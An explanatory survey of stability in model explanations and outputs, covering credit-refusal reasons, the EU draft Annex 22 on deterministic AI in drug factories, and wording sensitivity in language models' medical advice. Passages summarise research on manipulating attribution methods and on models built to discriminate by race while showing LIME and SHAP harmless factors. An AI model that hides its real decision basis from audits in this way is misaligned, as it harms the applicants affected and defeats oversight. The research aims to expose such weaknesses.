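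The Shapley values are stable, but they are not always a good explanation. An applicant with ratings of 0.50 for income and 0.90 for credit history also gets values of 0.25 and 0.25, even though the credit history is well above the pass mark and improving it would not raise the score. The problem is the reference of zero, because values measured from zero explain why the score is not lower. Measured from a perfect application with two ratings of 1, the shortfall of 0.50 divides into 0.45 for income and 0.05 for credit history. With the same reference, the original two applicants get 0.255 and 0.245, in opposite orders, so this reference is nearly as stable and much more useful for explaining a refusal.

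### Why a limit on the gain is not enough

The minimum of two ratings has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so its output never changes by more than its input. Its gradient, which serves as the explanation, is nevertheless unstable. Between the two applicants, the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of about 1.41, while the applications are about 0.0141 apart. The explanation therefore has a gain of 100. The gain would be 1,000 if the ratings differed by 0.001 instead of 0.01, and it increases without limit as the difference shrinks.

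The rate at which a slope changes is called curvature. If the curvature never exceeds H, then for any two inputs x and y

|gradient at x − gradient at y| ≤ H|x − y|.

A Lipschitz constant L limits how steep the function is, and H limits how fast its slopes change, but neither limit implies the other. The soft sensor formula 50a − 49b has L of about 70, but its slopes are the same everywhere, so H is zero and its gradient explanation never changes. The minimum of a and b has L = 1 but no finite H, because its slopes switch abruptly where a = b.

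A lender would usually multiply each slope by the applicant's distance from a reference value. When the application changes, both the distance and the slope can change, so the gain of this explanation is at most

L + R × H,

where R is the largest distance from the reference in any one input. Keeping it stable takes a limit on the gain as well as a limit on the curvature.

One way to limit the curvature is to round off the crease. The function

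−t × ln(e^(−a/t) + e^(−b/t))

is a smooth version of the minimum, and t sets how much it is rounded. With t = 0.1, the slopes for the first applicant are about 0.52 and 0.48, and H is 5. The price is that the score can be up to 0.07 lower than the true minimum. With t = 0.01 the score is off by at most 0.007, but H is 50 and the slopes are 0.73 and 0.27. The designer has to trade a stable explanation against the rule the lender actually wanted.

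Exact Shapley values with a fixed reference are stable whenever the model's outputs are stable, even without a limit on curvature. Each value is an average of differences between two scores. If the application changes by d, each score changes by at most L × d, so the Shapley value changes by at most 2L × d. This bound does not apply to decision trees, which have no finite L, and it does not cover errors from random sampling.

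### Early experiments

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola compared the stability of LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods on standard tabular datasets and images of handwritten digits. For each test case, they estimated a local Lipschitz constant by searching for the nearby input whose explanation differed most relative to its distance. Explanations often changed a great deal where the prediction hardly did, and LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than the gradient methods, the reverse of the ranking in the example above. A likely reason is that LIME and SHAP both estimate their results from a limited number of altered inputs, so a particular piece of software may give unstable results even though Shapley values are stable in theory.

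*Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) measured how far explanations could be changed without changing the label. The researchers took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly and altered each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Even when the direction of each change was random, the 1,000 pixels ranked most important before and after the change overlapped by less than 30 percent on average, for all three attribution methods tested. Deliberately chosen changes altered the explanations more. Because 1,000 pixels are about 2 percent of a picture, a 30 percent overlap is still far better than chance, but a person looking at individual pixels would be misled.

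In the same year, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues showed in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* that imperceptible changes to a picture could make its explanation resemble almost any target they chose, while the network's output stayed nearly the same. This worked for six attribution methods. They traced the weakness to curvature and proposed replacing each ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a rounded version, the same remedy as rounding off the minimum.

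The danger for lending is probably smaller than these results suggest. An attacker can adjust tens of thousands of inputs together in a photograph, but a credit application may have only twenty. Applicants also gain nothing by distorting their own explanations. The lender, however, could benefit from choosing the method, reference and neighbourhood that produce the least embarrassing reasons.

### Is an explanation only as good as the forecast?

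*How Understanding Forecast Uncertainty Resolves the Explainability Problem in Machine Learning Models* (Breeden, 2025), released in early 2026, is the most direct recent work on credit. Breeden argues that lenders ask their questions in the wrong order and should check whether the forecast is usable for an applicant before explaining the score. The explanation should be stable when the forecast is usable. Otherwise, there is nothing worth explaining, and the lender should fall back on a simpler model such as logistic regression.

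Breeden tested the link between uncertainty and instability on four artificial functions, using two measures of each:

- One measure of uncertainty is how widely the output varies when the inputs vary a little at random. Its counterpart for instability is the size of the local slope.
- The other measure of uncertainty is how badly LIME's linear formula fits the model nearby. Its counterpart is how much the slopes vary from place to place.

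The size of the slope correlated with the spread of the output at more than 0.99 in all four functions. The variation in slopes correlated with the logarithm of the misfit at 0.95 or more. The size of the slope and the variation in slopes were almost unrelated, which is consistent with the distinction between gain and curvature.

The first correlation is much less impressive than it looks, because the two measures are nearly the same quantity. Breeden's derivation shows that when the inputs vary by a small amount, the spread of the output is that amount times the slope. Both measures therefore describe the stability of the output rather than of its explanation. By this standard, the explanation of 50a − 49b would count as very unstable, although it never changes. The second correlation is more relevant, but it too is partly built into the measures, because a straight line fits badly where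 slopes vary.

Breeden also measured how often the same inputs remained the most important after a small perturbation, the measure closest to what matters for a refusal letter. It was almost unrelated to either kind of uncertainty, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.30. If the argument were right, the correlations would have been strongly negative. Breeden notes that the measure is unreliable where a model is flat or several inputs matter about equally, but applicants with several equally weak points are the ones whose reasons for refusal might change.

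A score that is the minimum of two ratings is a counterexample to the general claim. Suppose both ratings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The score has a standard deviation of about 0.008 for an applicant with two equal ratings, compared with 0.01 for someone whose ratings are far apart. For the applicant with equal ratings, the best linear formula misses the score by only about 0.004. The forecast would count as usable by both measures, since these figures are small compared with the 0.10 distance to the pass mark, but the gradient explanation can still switch completely from one rating to the other.

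Neither measure of uncertainty uses repayment data, so both show only whether the output is steady, not whether it is right. Breeden used no credit data, arguing that public datasets such as US mortgage defaults contain too little nonlinearity to be interesting. If the same is true of lenders' own data, lenders' explanations may be more stable than any of these examples suggest.

Under the fallback, two nearly identical applicants could fall on opposite sides of the uncertainty limit. The lender would then judge them with different models and probably give them different reasons. Breeden's advice about the order of questions is still sound. If a rounding error in someone's income could turn a refusal into an acceptance, the lender should deal with that before working on the wording of the letter.

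### When an explanation should change

Suppose a lender's model uses savings only for people who earn less than $30,000, and the lender refuses two applicants who earn $29,900 and $30,100. Savings may be a real reason for the first refusal but played no part in the second, so the explanations should differ. Under Regulation B, naming savings in the second letter would be false. If the lender dislikes the abrupt difference, it has to change the model, for example by phasing out the role of savings between incomes of $25,000 and $35,000.

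The stability of an explanation is no evidence that it is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the model uses its inputs. A lender that gave "income" as the reason for every refusal would have perfectly stable explanations, however its model made decisions. Breeden cites experiments in which some attribution methods produced similar pictures for a trained network and for one with random weights, so those explanations could not have depended much on what the network had learned. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial variations that both methods use, and the explanations then listed harmless factors.

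Explanations should follow the model's logic, so a lender should not smooth one just to make it look steady. But the gradient in the example of the two ratings is still inadequate, because it is faithful only for changes of up to 0.01, and an applicant at 0.50 needs to know what would raise the score to 0.60. It seems reasonable to require that an explanation hold over the changes an applicant would have to make. A lender can check this by raising the named factor to an acceptable level and running the model again. If the score barely moves, the explanation in the letter is incomplete.

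Another option is to tell applicants what would have led to acceptance, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. An applicant rated 0.50 for income and 0.51 for credit history would have needed increases of 0.10 and 0.09. The other applicant would have needed 0.09 and 0.10. Both explanations are accurate, and they barely differ. In February 2025, the European Union's highest court considered the case of a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be a sufficient explanation. US law does not require this.

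Counterfactual explanations can be unstable too. If the score were the higher of the two ratings, the easiest advice for the first applicant would be to raise credit history by 0.09, and for the second to raise income by 0.09. This instability does little harm, because either applicant could follow the other's advice and qualify with an improvement of 0.10 instead of 0.09. When two similar applicants get different explanations, a useful check is whether each explanation would also be true for the other person. If so, the lender could state both. In the savings example, the explanations would not be true for the other person, so the letters should differ.

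None of the official texts calls for lenders to measure any of this. A fact sheet from the research organisation FinRegLab (2026) comes closest. It suggests that lenders validate how reliable an explanation technique is in the context where they use it. A lender could do this by taking a sample of refused applications, making ordinary changes to them, such as using the card balance from three days later, and counting how often the principal reasons stay the same. If the score is steady but the reasons change, the cause is the explanation method or a crease like the one in the minimum.

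### What monotonic models fix

A model is monotonic in an input if improving that input, while the others stay the same, never lowers the score. Developers can build this in, for example by allowing only weights of zero or more throughout a neural network in which higher values of every input are better, or by rejecting any split in a decision tree that would break the rule.

Monotonicity prevents some absurd explanations. Overlapping inputs can end up with large coefficients of opposite sign, as with the two thermometers on a distillation column. If total debt and monthly repayments nearly always rise together, a model might lower the score for higher debt but raise it for higher repayments, and a refused applicant could be told that their repayments are too low. A monotonic model cannot produce that reason. Also, when Shapley values are calculated from a single reference applicant, a factor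 on which the applicant beats the reference can never count as a reason for refusal. This is because replacing a reference value with a better one never lowers the score, whatever order the values are replaced in.

A monotonic model can still give unstable explanations. The minimum of two ratings is monotonic, for example, but its gradient switches from one input to the other. A monotonic model's slopes can't become negative, but they can drop abruptly to zero. So an applicant who improves the stated factor will not lose points, but may not gain any. Monotonicity also doesn't limit the size of the gain, since a score that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point is monotonic.

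Some inputs also don't raise or lower credit risk consistently. Having no credit cards leaves a lender with little to judge, while having fifteen may suggest financial strain. Forcing the score to only rise or only fall as the number of cards increases would therefore make the model worse.

The guarantee is also narrower than an applicant might expect, because the other inputs seldom stay the same when one changes. Somebody who pays off and closes their oldest loan reduces their debt, which can only help in a monotonic model. But if the lender measures credit history by the age of the oldest open account, closing the loan also shortens that history, and the total score may fall. An applicant who acts on a letter that gives only "amount of debt" as the reason could therefore end up with a lower score, even though the letter complies with Regulation B.

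## Drug manufacturing in Europe: a draft rule that identical inputs give identical outputs

In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, which covers artificial intelligence, for the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which drug factories must follow. Under the draft, a model may make critical decisions only if it is deterministic, meaning that identical inputs always give identical outputs. This sounds much stricter than US credit rules, which require lenders to give accurate reasons but do not require those reasons to stay the same when an application barely changes.

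Inspectors from the EU's national authorities wrote the draft at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), together with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of inspectorates. It began as part of a revision of the rules on computerised systems, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). It would also affect factories outside Europe, which must meet EU rules if they export there.

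### What the draft requires

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers models that are trained on data and directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static (they stop learning before they go into use) and deterministic. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". If they are used for less critical work, a qualified person must make sure their output is suitable.

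For the models it permits, the draft has these main requirements:

- The manufacturer describes the inputs, including all common and rare variations, and tests the model on data that reflect them.
- An expert in the process sets the pass marks before testing. They must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces.
- During testing, the system records which features contributed to each decision, where applicable with attribution methods such as SHAP or LIME, and somebody reviews them.
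- The system logs the model's confidence, and the manufacturer considers marking very uncertain cases "undecided".
- The manufacturer evaluates every change to the model, the system or the process, and justifies any decision not to retest.
- In operation, the manufacturer monitors the model's performance and watches for drift in the inputs.

None of these clauses limits how much an output may change when the input changes only slightly. The requirement to test common and rare variations comes closest, but a manufacturer can meet it without comparing the outputs from two nearly identical inputs.

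### Two models with the same test result

In a factory, a model rarely receives exactly the same input twice. Two photographs of the same tablet differ slightly in noise, lighting and position. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same image file, but it may accept the tablet in one photograph and reject it in the other.

An ordinary accuracy test can miss instability under small input changes. Suppose a manufacturer photographs 10,000 tablets once each, and two deterministic models each classify 99 percent of them correctly. Model A always misclassifies the same 1 percent of tablets, perhaps those with faint cracks. Model B can misclassify any tablet, and does so in 1 percent of photographs, depending on camera noise. If the manufacturer photographs every tablet twice, model A gives the same result both times for every tablet, while model B gives two different results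 for about 2 percent of them.

The difference matters if operators send rejected tablets through the machine again to save good product. Over ten passes, model B would have an almost 10 percent chance of accepting a defective tablet at least once, while model A would keep rejecting any defective tablet it had rejected the first time. But model B's errors are easier to reduce. If the noise in the photographs is independent, a majority vote over three photographs would lower model B's error rate from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent, but it would not lower model A's.

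The draft leaves the choice of test measures open, so a manufacturer could already measure how stable a model's outputs are under small input changes. It would photograph each test tablet several times and require a minimum rate of agreement among the model's outputs. A natural baseline is how often human inspectors agree with themselves when they see the same tablets twice. Few factories may have that figure. Drapeau (2026) writes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to replace.

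Knowing the gain would help with other clauses too. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, an industry body, objected that the "full sample space" to be covered by test data could be taken to mean every possible input (ISPE (2025)). With a limit on the gain, each test result would also apply to nearby inputs, though for whole photographs only to very near ones. Knowing the gain would also help with change control. If a lamp that is 1 percent brighter raises a tablet's score by up to 0.02, a new lamp that is 3 percent brighter may raise it by about 0.06, and the manufacturer can judge whether that calls for a retest.

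The draft's requirement for identical outputs also covers only the model, not the recorded explanation. LIME is partly random, so two runs on the same photograph can highlight different features. To make the record repeatable, a manufacturer would have to use the same random numbers in every run, which would hide the variation without making the explanation more reliable.

### "Undecided" tablets

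Suppose the model gives each tablet a score from 0 to 1, and the machine accepts scores of 0.5 or more. If a tablet scores 0.505 in one photograph and 0.495 in the next, the machine accepts it the first time and rejects it the second, although the score changed by only 0.01.

The manufacturer could follow the draft's suggestion and mark scores from 0.4 to 0.6 "undecided", then have a person inspect those tablets. A score would then have to move by more than 0.2 to turn an accept into a reject. But a small change can still alter the result at either edge of the band. A change from 0.395 to 0.405 turns a reject into "undecided", and a change from 0.595 to 0.605 turns "undecided" into an accept.

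The harm done by an edge depends on how inspectors judge the undecided tablets near it. If they accept 95 percent of those that score just below 0.6, crossing the upper edge changes the final outcome for only the other 5 percent, whereas crossing the old cut-off changed it for every tablet. If they accept only half, crossing the edge changes the outcome for the other half, and the band is probably too narrow. The manufacturer can therefore widen the band until the inspectors' decisions near each edge nearly always match the model's.

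A wider band gives inspectors more tablets to examine. If 3 in 1,000 tablets fall inside it and the factory makes a million a day, they must check 3,000, which takes about four hours at five seconds each. They may also become careless if the model is nearly always right. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, a paper from the international drug makers' federation, names this "automation bias" as a risk of relying on human oversight.

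The band doesn't protect against large jumps in the score. If a speck of dust moves a score from 0.9 to 0.1, the tablet goes straight from accept to reject, with high confidence both times. Repeated photographs of the same tablet would show how often this happens, which can't be determined from the confidence log alone.

Human review can miss similar errors. The draft lets a manufacturer test a model less if a person makes the final decision and the manufacturer monitors that person's performance. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that rated the risk of departures from procedure. It was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile". At a packaging site, where reports did not contain these words, it rated every event medium or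 low, including some that deserved a high rating. Reviewers approved each rating because it looked plausible, and a check for determinism would not have caught the error either. The pattern appeared only when somebody compared several months of results.

### Why a language model varies at its most predictable setting

A language model writes by scoring every possible next word (or piece of a word), adding one to the text and repeating the process. The software usually picks at random among the likely words, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the word with the highest score, the same question often still gets different answers.

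A computer rounds each result to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose it keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

The same additions in the same order always produce the same rounding error, so rounding alone does not make a program's output vary. But a busy server handles several users' requests together, in a batch, and its chips may divide up the sums differently for a batch of three than for a batch of thirty. The order of the arithmetic for one user can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites research by Thinking Machines Lab that identified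 this as the main cause of varying outputs. In one of the company's tests, a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero.

The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which word has the highest score and is therefore chosen, just as a tiny change in a measurement can change whether a tablet is accepted. If "rose" scores 12.5001 and "increased" scores 12.5000, a very small error can reverse their order. Every later word depends on the one chosen, so the two answers may have little in common after that. If the chance of a reversal is 1 in 1,000 at each word, a 20-word answer has a 2 percent chance of varying and a 500-word answer has a 39 percent chance.

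The inputs to the server as a whole were not identical, because the batch was different. The nondeterminism the user sees is therefore a failure of output stability, in which a perturbation much smaller than any typing error changes the text.

Rounding on a graphics processor can also make a tablet classifier's score vary, but the verdict changes only if the score is almost exactly at the cut-off. Taken literally, the draft would still exclude a classifier whose score varied in the seventh decimal place, because it allows no tolerance. It would also permit a classifier that reversed its verdict because of a speck of dust, as long as identical inputs always gave identical outputs.

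Outputs can also vary because a system that looks up documents before answering may give them to the model in a different order each time, which changes the input. Khatchadourian and Franco also mention faults in the software that runs a model, such as one that caused random anomalies in Anthropic's Claude in 2025, only at certain batch sizes.

### The financial-task experiment

In November 2025, Khatchadourian and Franco, both of IBM, reported how often five language models repeated themselves exactly. They used three tasks:

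- answering questions about the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, with citations;
- writing short client messages in a fixed format, with a compulsory disclaimer;
- turning questions into queries for a database of invented transactions.

Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, which allows a little randomness. There were 480 runs in total. Two answers counted as identical only if every character matched. The table gives the share of identical answers, with model sizes in billions of parameters where the study states them.

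| Model | Annual reports | Client messages | Database queries | Annual reports at temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Granite 3 (8) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 75% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 88% | 100% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The first three columns of results are for temperature zero. Questions about the annual reports produced the most variation, and database queries, which leave little freedom in wording, produced the least. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work, and that variation in very large models is a property of their architecture.

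The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The five models came from different makers and differ in more than size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. GPT-OSS, for example, writes out its reasoning before it answers, so there are more words at which two runs can diverge. It also ran on a cloud service where the researchers did not control the whole batch, although Granite's outputs did not vary on the same service. The researchers themselves describe work at Thinking Machines Lab that counts against that conclusion. The company got exact repeatability by changing how the server does its arithmetic, without making the model smaller.

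The samples are also small. Getting the same answer in all 16 runs is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a model that varies in nearly a fifth of runs. Showing that it varies in fewer than 1 percent would take about 300 identical runs. The test of a busy server may also have been too light. Qwen's answers stayed identical when 16 requests arrived at once, but they took five times as long, which suggests that many requests waited in a queue instead of sharing a batch.

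Exact matching treats a changed comma the same as a changed profit figure, so Khatchadourian and Franco also defined a measure of factual differences, which counts changed citations and numbers that differ by more than 5 percent. They acknowledge that neither measure shows whether an answer is right. Every run repeated the same request, so the experiment tested determinism but not how the models respond to nearly identical requests.

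All five models are now well behind the best ones, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The mechanism still applies wherever a server's arithmetic depends on its load.

### Fixes, and what they fix

The most thorough remedy is to make the server do its arithmetic in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published a method for this in September 2025, and vLLM and SGLang, open-source programs that many companies use to run language models, have since added modes that do this. These modes are slower because the server can no longer arrange the work in the fastest way for each batch.

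Users can remove other causes of variation themselves. Khatchadourian and Franco put the retrieved passages in a fixed order, set the random number generator to the same starting value each time, and recorded the exact version of the model and the documents. In their earlier tests without such measures, outputs had varied even at temperature zero.

A much easier method is to store the first answer to every request and return it whenever that request is repeated. This makes any system deterministic for repeated requests, even one whose answers are made up, so determinism is weak evidence of quality.

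Repeatable output can even hide useful information. If a model gives seven different answers in ten runs, a reviewer knows that the choice between them was close. Once the arithmetic has a fixed order, the model gives the same answer every time, and the reviewer can no longer see that the choice was close. For important decisions, Khatchadourian and Franco suggest running the model several times and going ahead only if the answers agree. Disagreement then serves as a warning, much as two disagreeing soft sensors can warn an operator of a faulty thermometer. However, agreement between runs does not protect against an error that the model makes every time.

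### The case for allowing probabilistic models

In its October 2025 comments, ISPE asked regulators to permit dynamic, probabilistic and generative models in critical uses if manufacturers evaluate them rigorously and justify them by risk. It argued that a ban would hold back innovation and that dividing uses into critical and non-critical is too crude. The draft does not define the "direct impact" that makes a use critical, while existing international guidance sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality. ISPE also proposed measures better suited to probabilistic outputs, such as calibration, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

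IFPMA calls the draft very prescriptive. It points out that EU annexes are regulation, not just guidance, so a poor rule would be hard to work around and might spread to other countries through PIC/S. It also thinks people may hold digital systems to a higher standard than the humans those systems replace.

Drapeau develops that last point. Drug makers already rely on processes that vary, such as potency tests on living cells, and on staff who may judge the same case differently on different days. They manage this variation by measuring it, setting limits and monitoring the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a similar approach to AI in its January 2025 draft guidance, which proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a particular use.

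A limit on variation can be stricter than the draft's determinism clause. For example, a requirement that repeated photographs of a tablet get the same verdict 99.9 percent of the time would exclude model B, which the clause allows.

### The case for excluding them

The draft gives no reasons for the exclusion, but several of its other clauses suggest some. Drapeau identifies four that are hard to apply to a language model:

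- Test data must be independent of the training data, but a manufacturer cannot check this if it doesn't know what the model was trained on.
- The system must record what contributed to a decision, but a language model's account of its own reasoning is more generated text and may not describe the real computation.
- Uncertain cases should be flagged, but the probability of a word is not the probability that a statement is true.
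- Changes need control, but a supplier may alter a model on its own servers without the customer noticing.

These four problems are serious, but random outputs don't cause them. A language model would still have all four if its arithmetic were perfectly repeatable, while a small tablet classifier could have none of them even with a little random noise in its score. Determinism is therefore a poor test of whether a model is acceptable, even if the inspectors are right to keep today's language models out of critical decisions.

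Determinism does help with inspections. If a patient complains about a broken tablet, an inspector can run the stored photograph through the model again, and a different verdict proves that something has changed, perhaps without authorisation. With a probabilistic model, the inspector would need many runs to tell such a change from ordinary variation.

Human checks also may not always make up for a model's weaknesses. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

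### The expert workshop and the draft's status

The consultation closed in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations again asked regulators to allow generative AI in critical applications, and the regulators replied that they had no position yet (EMA (2026)). By May the regulators were considering a different approach. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters had to decide whether the text could focus on a model's impact on products and patients, and on how manufacturers can reduce the risks, instead of on whether the model is deterministic or probabilistic.

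EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open, and EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations on all six topics, including human oversight, validation and the limits of acceptable risk. On the second day the drafters reviewed the contributions in private.

On the workshop's web page, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked how reliably guardrails can prevent or contain invented data and wrong recommendations, what evidence would justify relying on them, and whether some critical decisions would be unsuitable for any combination of guardrails and oversight. These questions left open outcomes other than a general permission. EMA mentioned stress tests in one question but did not ask how far an output may move when the input hardly changes. It expected the workshop to produce a report.

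In February EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027. According to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the inspectors still plan to send the Commission a final text by the end of 2026, which is compatible with publication in early 2027. On 4 November 2026 Annex 22 was still a consultation draft, and its exclusion of generative models was unchanged.

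## Medical advice from language models: changes in wording that should not matter

The draft European rule for drug factories concerns identical inputs, but patients with the same illness rarely type identical messages. One may write in capitals, another may misspell symptoms, and a third may apologise for asking. If the medical facts are the same, the advice should be too. If a language model tells one of these patients to see a doctor today and another to rest at home, its output is unstable, and one of them has probably received bad advice.

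### What counts as a small change in text

Similar wording is a poor guide to similar meaning, as the first section explained, and this matters a great deal in medicine. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) gives "The patient has diabetees" as an example of a harmless error. But changing "I can feel my left arm" to "I cannot feel my left arm" adds only three letters and should change the answer from routine to urgent. A tester therefore needs a list of permitted kinds of change, and must check that each altered message still contains the same clinical facts.

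Checking that a reworded case keeps its medical meaning is difficult. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, asked a language model to rewrite 60 clinical cases in a patient's style without adding or removing any fact. A doctor who reviewed the results found that eight of them had still changed the content or the urgency. Four had softened signs of urgency, and one had changed the narrator from the patient to a relative. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, filter their rewordings with a program that tests whether the meaning follows from the original, a second language model as judge, and a clinical expert.

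A test of medical advice must also define when two answers count as the same, and it should compare their recommendations rather than their wording. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", with the same trial summaries for both questions. The conclusion about the treatment should stay the same even though the "yes" or "no" reverses. On a general measure of text similarity, answers to opposite questions were almost as alike as two answers to the same question. But the conclusions of answers to opposite questions agreed in only 72.0 percent of pairs, compared with 76.2 percent when the models answered the same question twice.

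### The 2025 study of altered messages

In a widely cited test from June 2025, *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues made nine kinds of change to patients' messages and measured how the models' advice changed. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The messages came from 61 invented cancer cases and 147 health questions posted on Reddit, after the team removed cases in which the patient's sex obviously mattered.

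Another model recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or have a test or referral. The team sampled three answers to each message, plus further answers to the unaltered messages to measure how often the advice changed by chance. The table shows how much more often than chance the advice on managing at home changed, in percentage points. The last column counts cases in which altering the message led a model to wrongly recommend managing at home, judged against clinicians' answers.

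| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to self-care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language ("Oh god", "really") | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language ("I think", "maybe") | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Sex swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Sex removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks for full stops | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
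| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Advice on visits and tests changed less, by 0.3 to 6.9 points. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so corrections elsewhere must have offset the new errors. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have missed the problem.

After most of the changes, the models were more likely to stop recommending a clinician visit for women than for men, including when the visit was necessary. With extra spaces, women received about 7 percent more wrong advice than men. Similar gaps appeared when the team removed all mention of sex and grouped patients by the sex the model guessed.

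The team also tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. Seven of the changes lowered accuracy by about 7 points on average. The loss was nearly the same in a conversation of several turns (7.6 points) as when the model received the whole case at once (7.5 points), although the paper describes the problem as worse in conversation.

Some of the changes were not very small. The typing errors affected 3 percent of characters, or 15 in a message of 500. Other changes may have altered the facts. In the paper's printed example of a message with the sex removed, the patient's record still lists a sex, the opposite of the original. This may be a misprint, but it shows why somebody should read the altered messages. All four models are several generations old, so the percentages do not describe the chatbots that patients use now.

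### Is the difference more than chance?

Language models often vary their answers even to the same message, so asking once before and once after a change proves little. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a more reliable procedure:

1. Collect the same number of answers to the original message and to the altered one.
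2. Score how similar each original answer is to every other original answer. This shows how much the answers vary by chance.
3. Score how similar each original answer is to every altered answer.
4. Measure the gap between the two sets of scores.
5. Mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two equal groups, and calculate the gap again. Repeat this many times.
6. Count how often a random division gives a gap at least as large as the real one. If this is rare, the change in the message probably had an effect.

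Rauba and colleagues score similarity with a program that represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, and they compare the whole spread of scores. A simpler version, which still shows how the test works, gives two answers a score of 1 if they make the same recommendation and 0 if they do not. The gap is the difference between the average scores.

Suppose nine of ten answers to the original message are "see a doctor today" and one is "stay at home". After the change, four are "see a doctor today" and six are "stay at home". The ten original answers form 45 pairs, of which 36 agree, so the average score is 0.80. Of the 100 pairs with one answer from before the change and one from after, 9 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 42 agree, so the average is 0.42. The gap between the two averages is 0.38.

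Of 999 random divisions, about 29 would give a gap that large. The p-value, which estimates how often chance alone would produce such a gap, is then

(29 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.03.

This is below 0.05, the usual limit, so the tester would conclude that the change affected the advice.

The procedure can miss a real difference because step 2 uses only the original answers. If the two sets are swapped, so that the original message gets the mixed answers, the gap is only 0.05 and the p-value is about 0.67, although the advice differs just as much. A tester can avoid this by running the test in both directions, but the second test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the limit for each has to fall to 0.025. The p-value in the example is slightly above that. With 20 answers to each message in the same proportions, the p-value drops to about 0.001, which would be low enough even for an audit of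 nine kinds of change in both directions, where the limit is 0.05 / 18, or about 0.003.

A high p-value does not prove that a model is stable. With ten answers to each message, a test would usually miss a drop from 90 to 70 percent in the share that recommend seeing a doctor. To show stability, the tester has to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and collect enough answers to rule out a larger one.

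A model that gives everybody the same advice would pass a test that checks only for stability. Rauba and colleagues therefore test two kinds of change to a patient's heart-risk record. Changing the patient's name should not affect the advice, but changing the cholesterol level enough to move the patient into another risk group should alter it.

### Is it this change, or any change?

Even an effect that exceeds chance may have little to do with the feature the tester altered. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's sex in 919 exam cases, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they reworded a single sentence instead, it changed 14.1 percent. The swap therefore gives no evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to the patient's sex.

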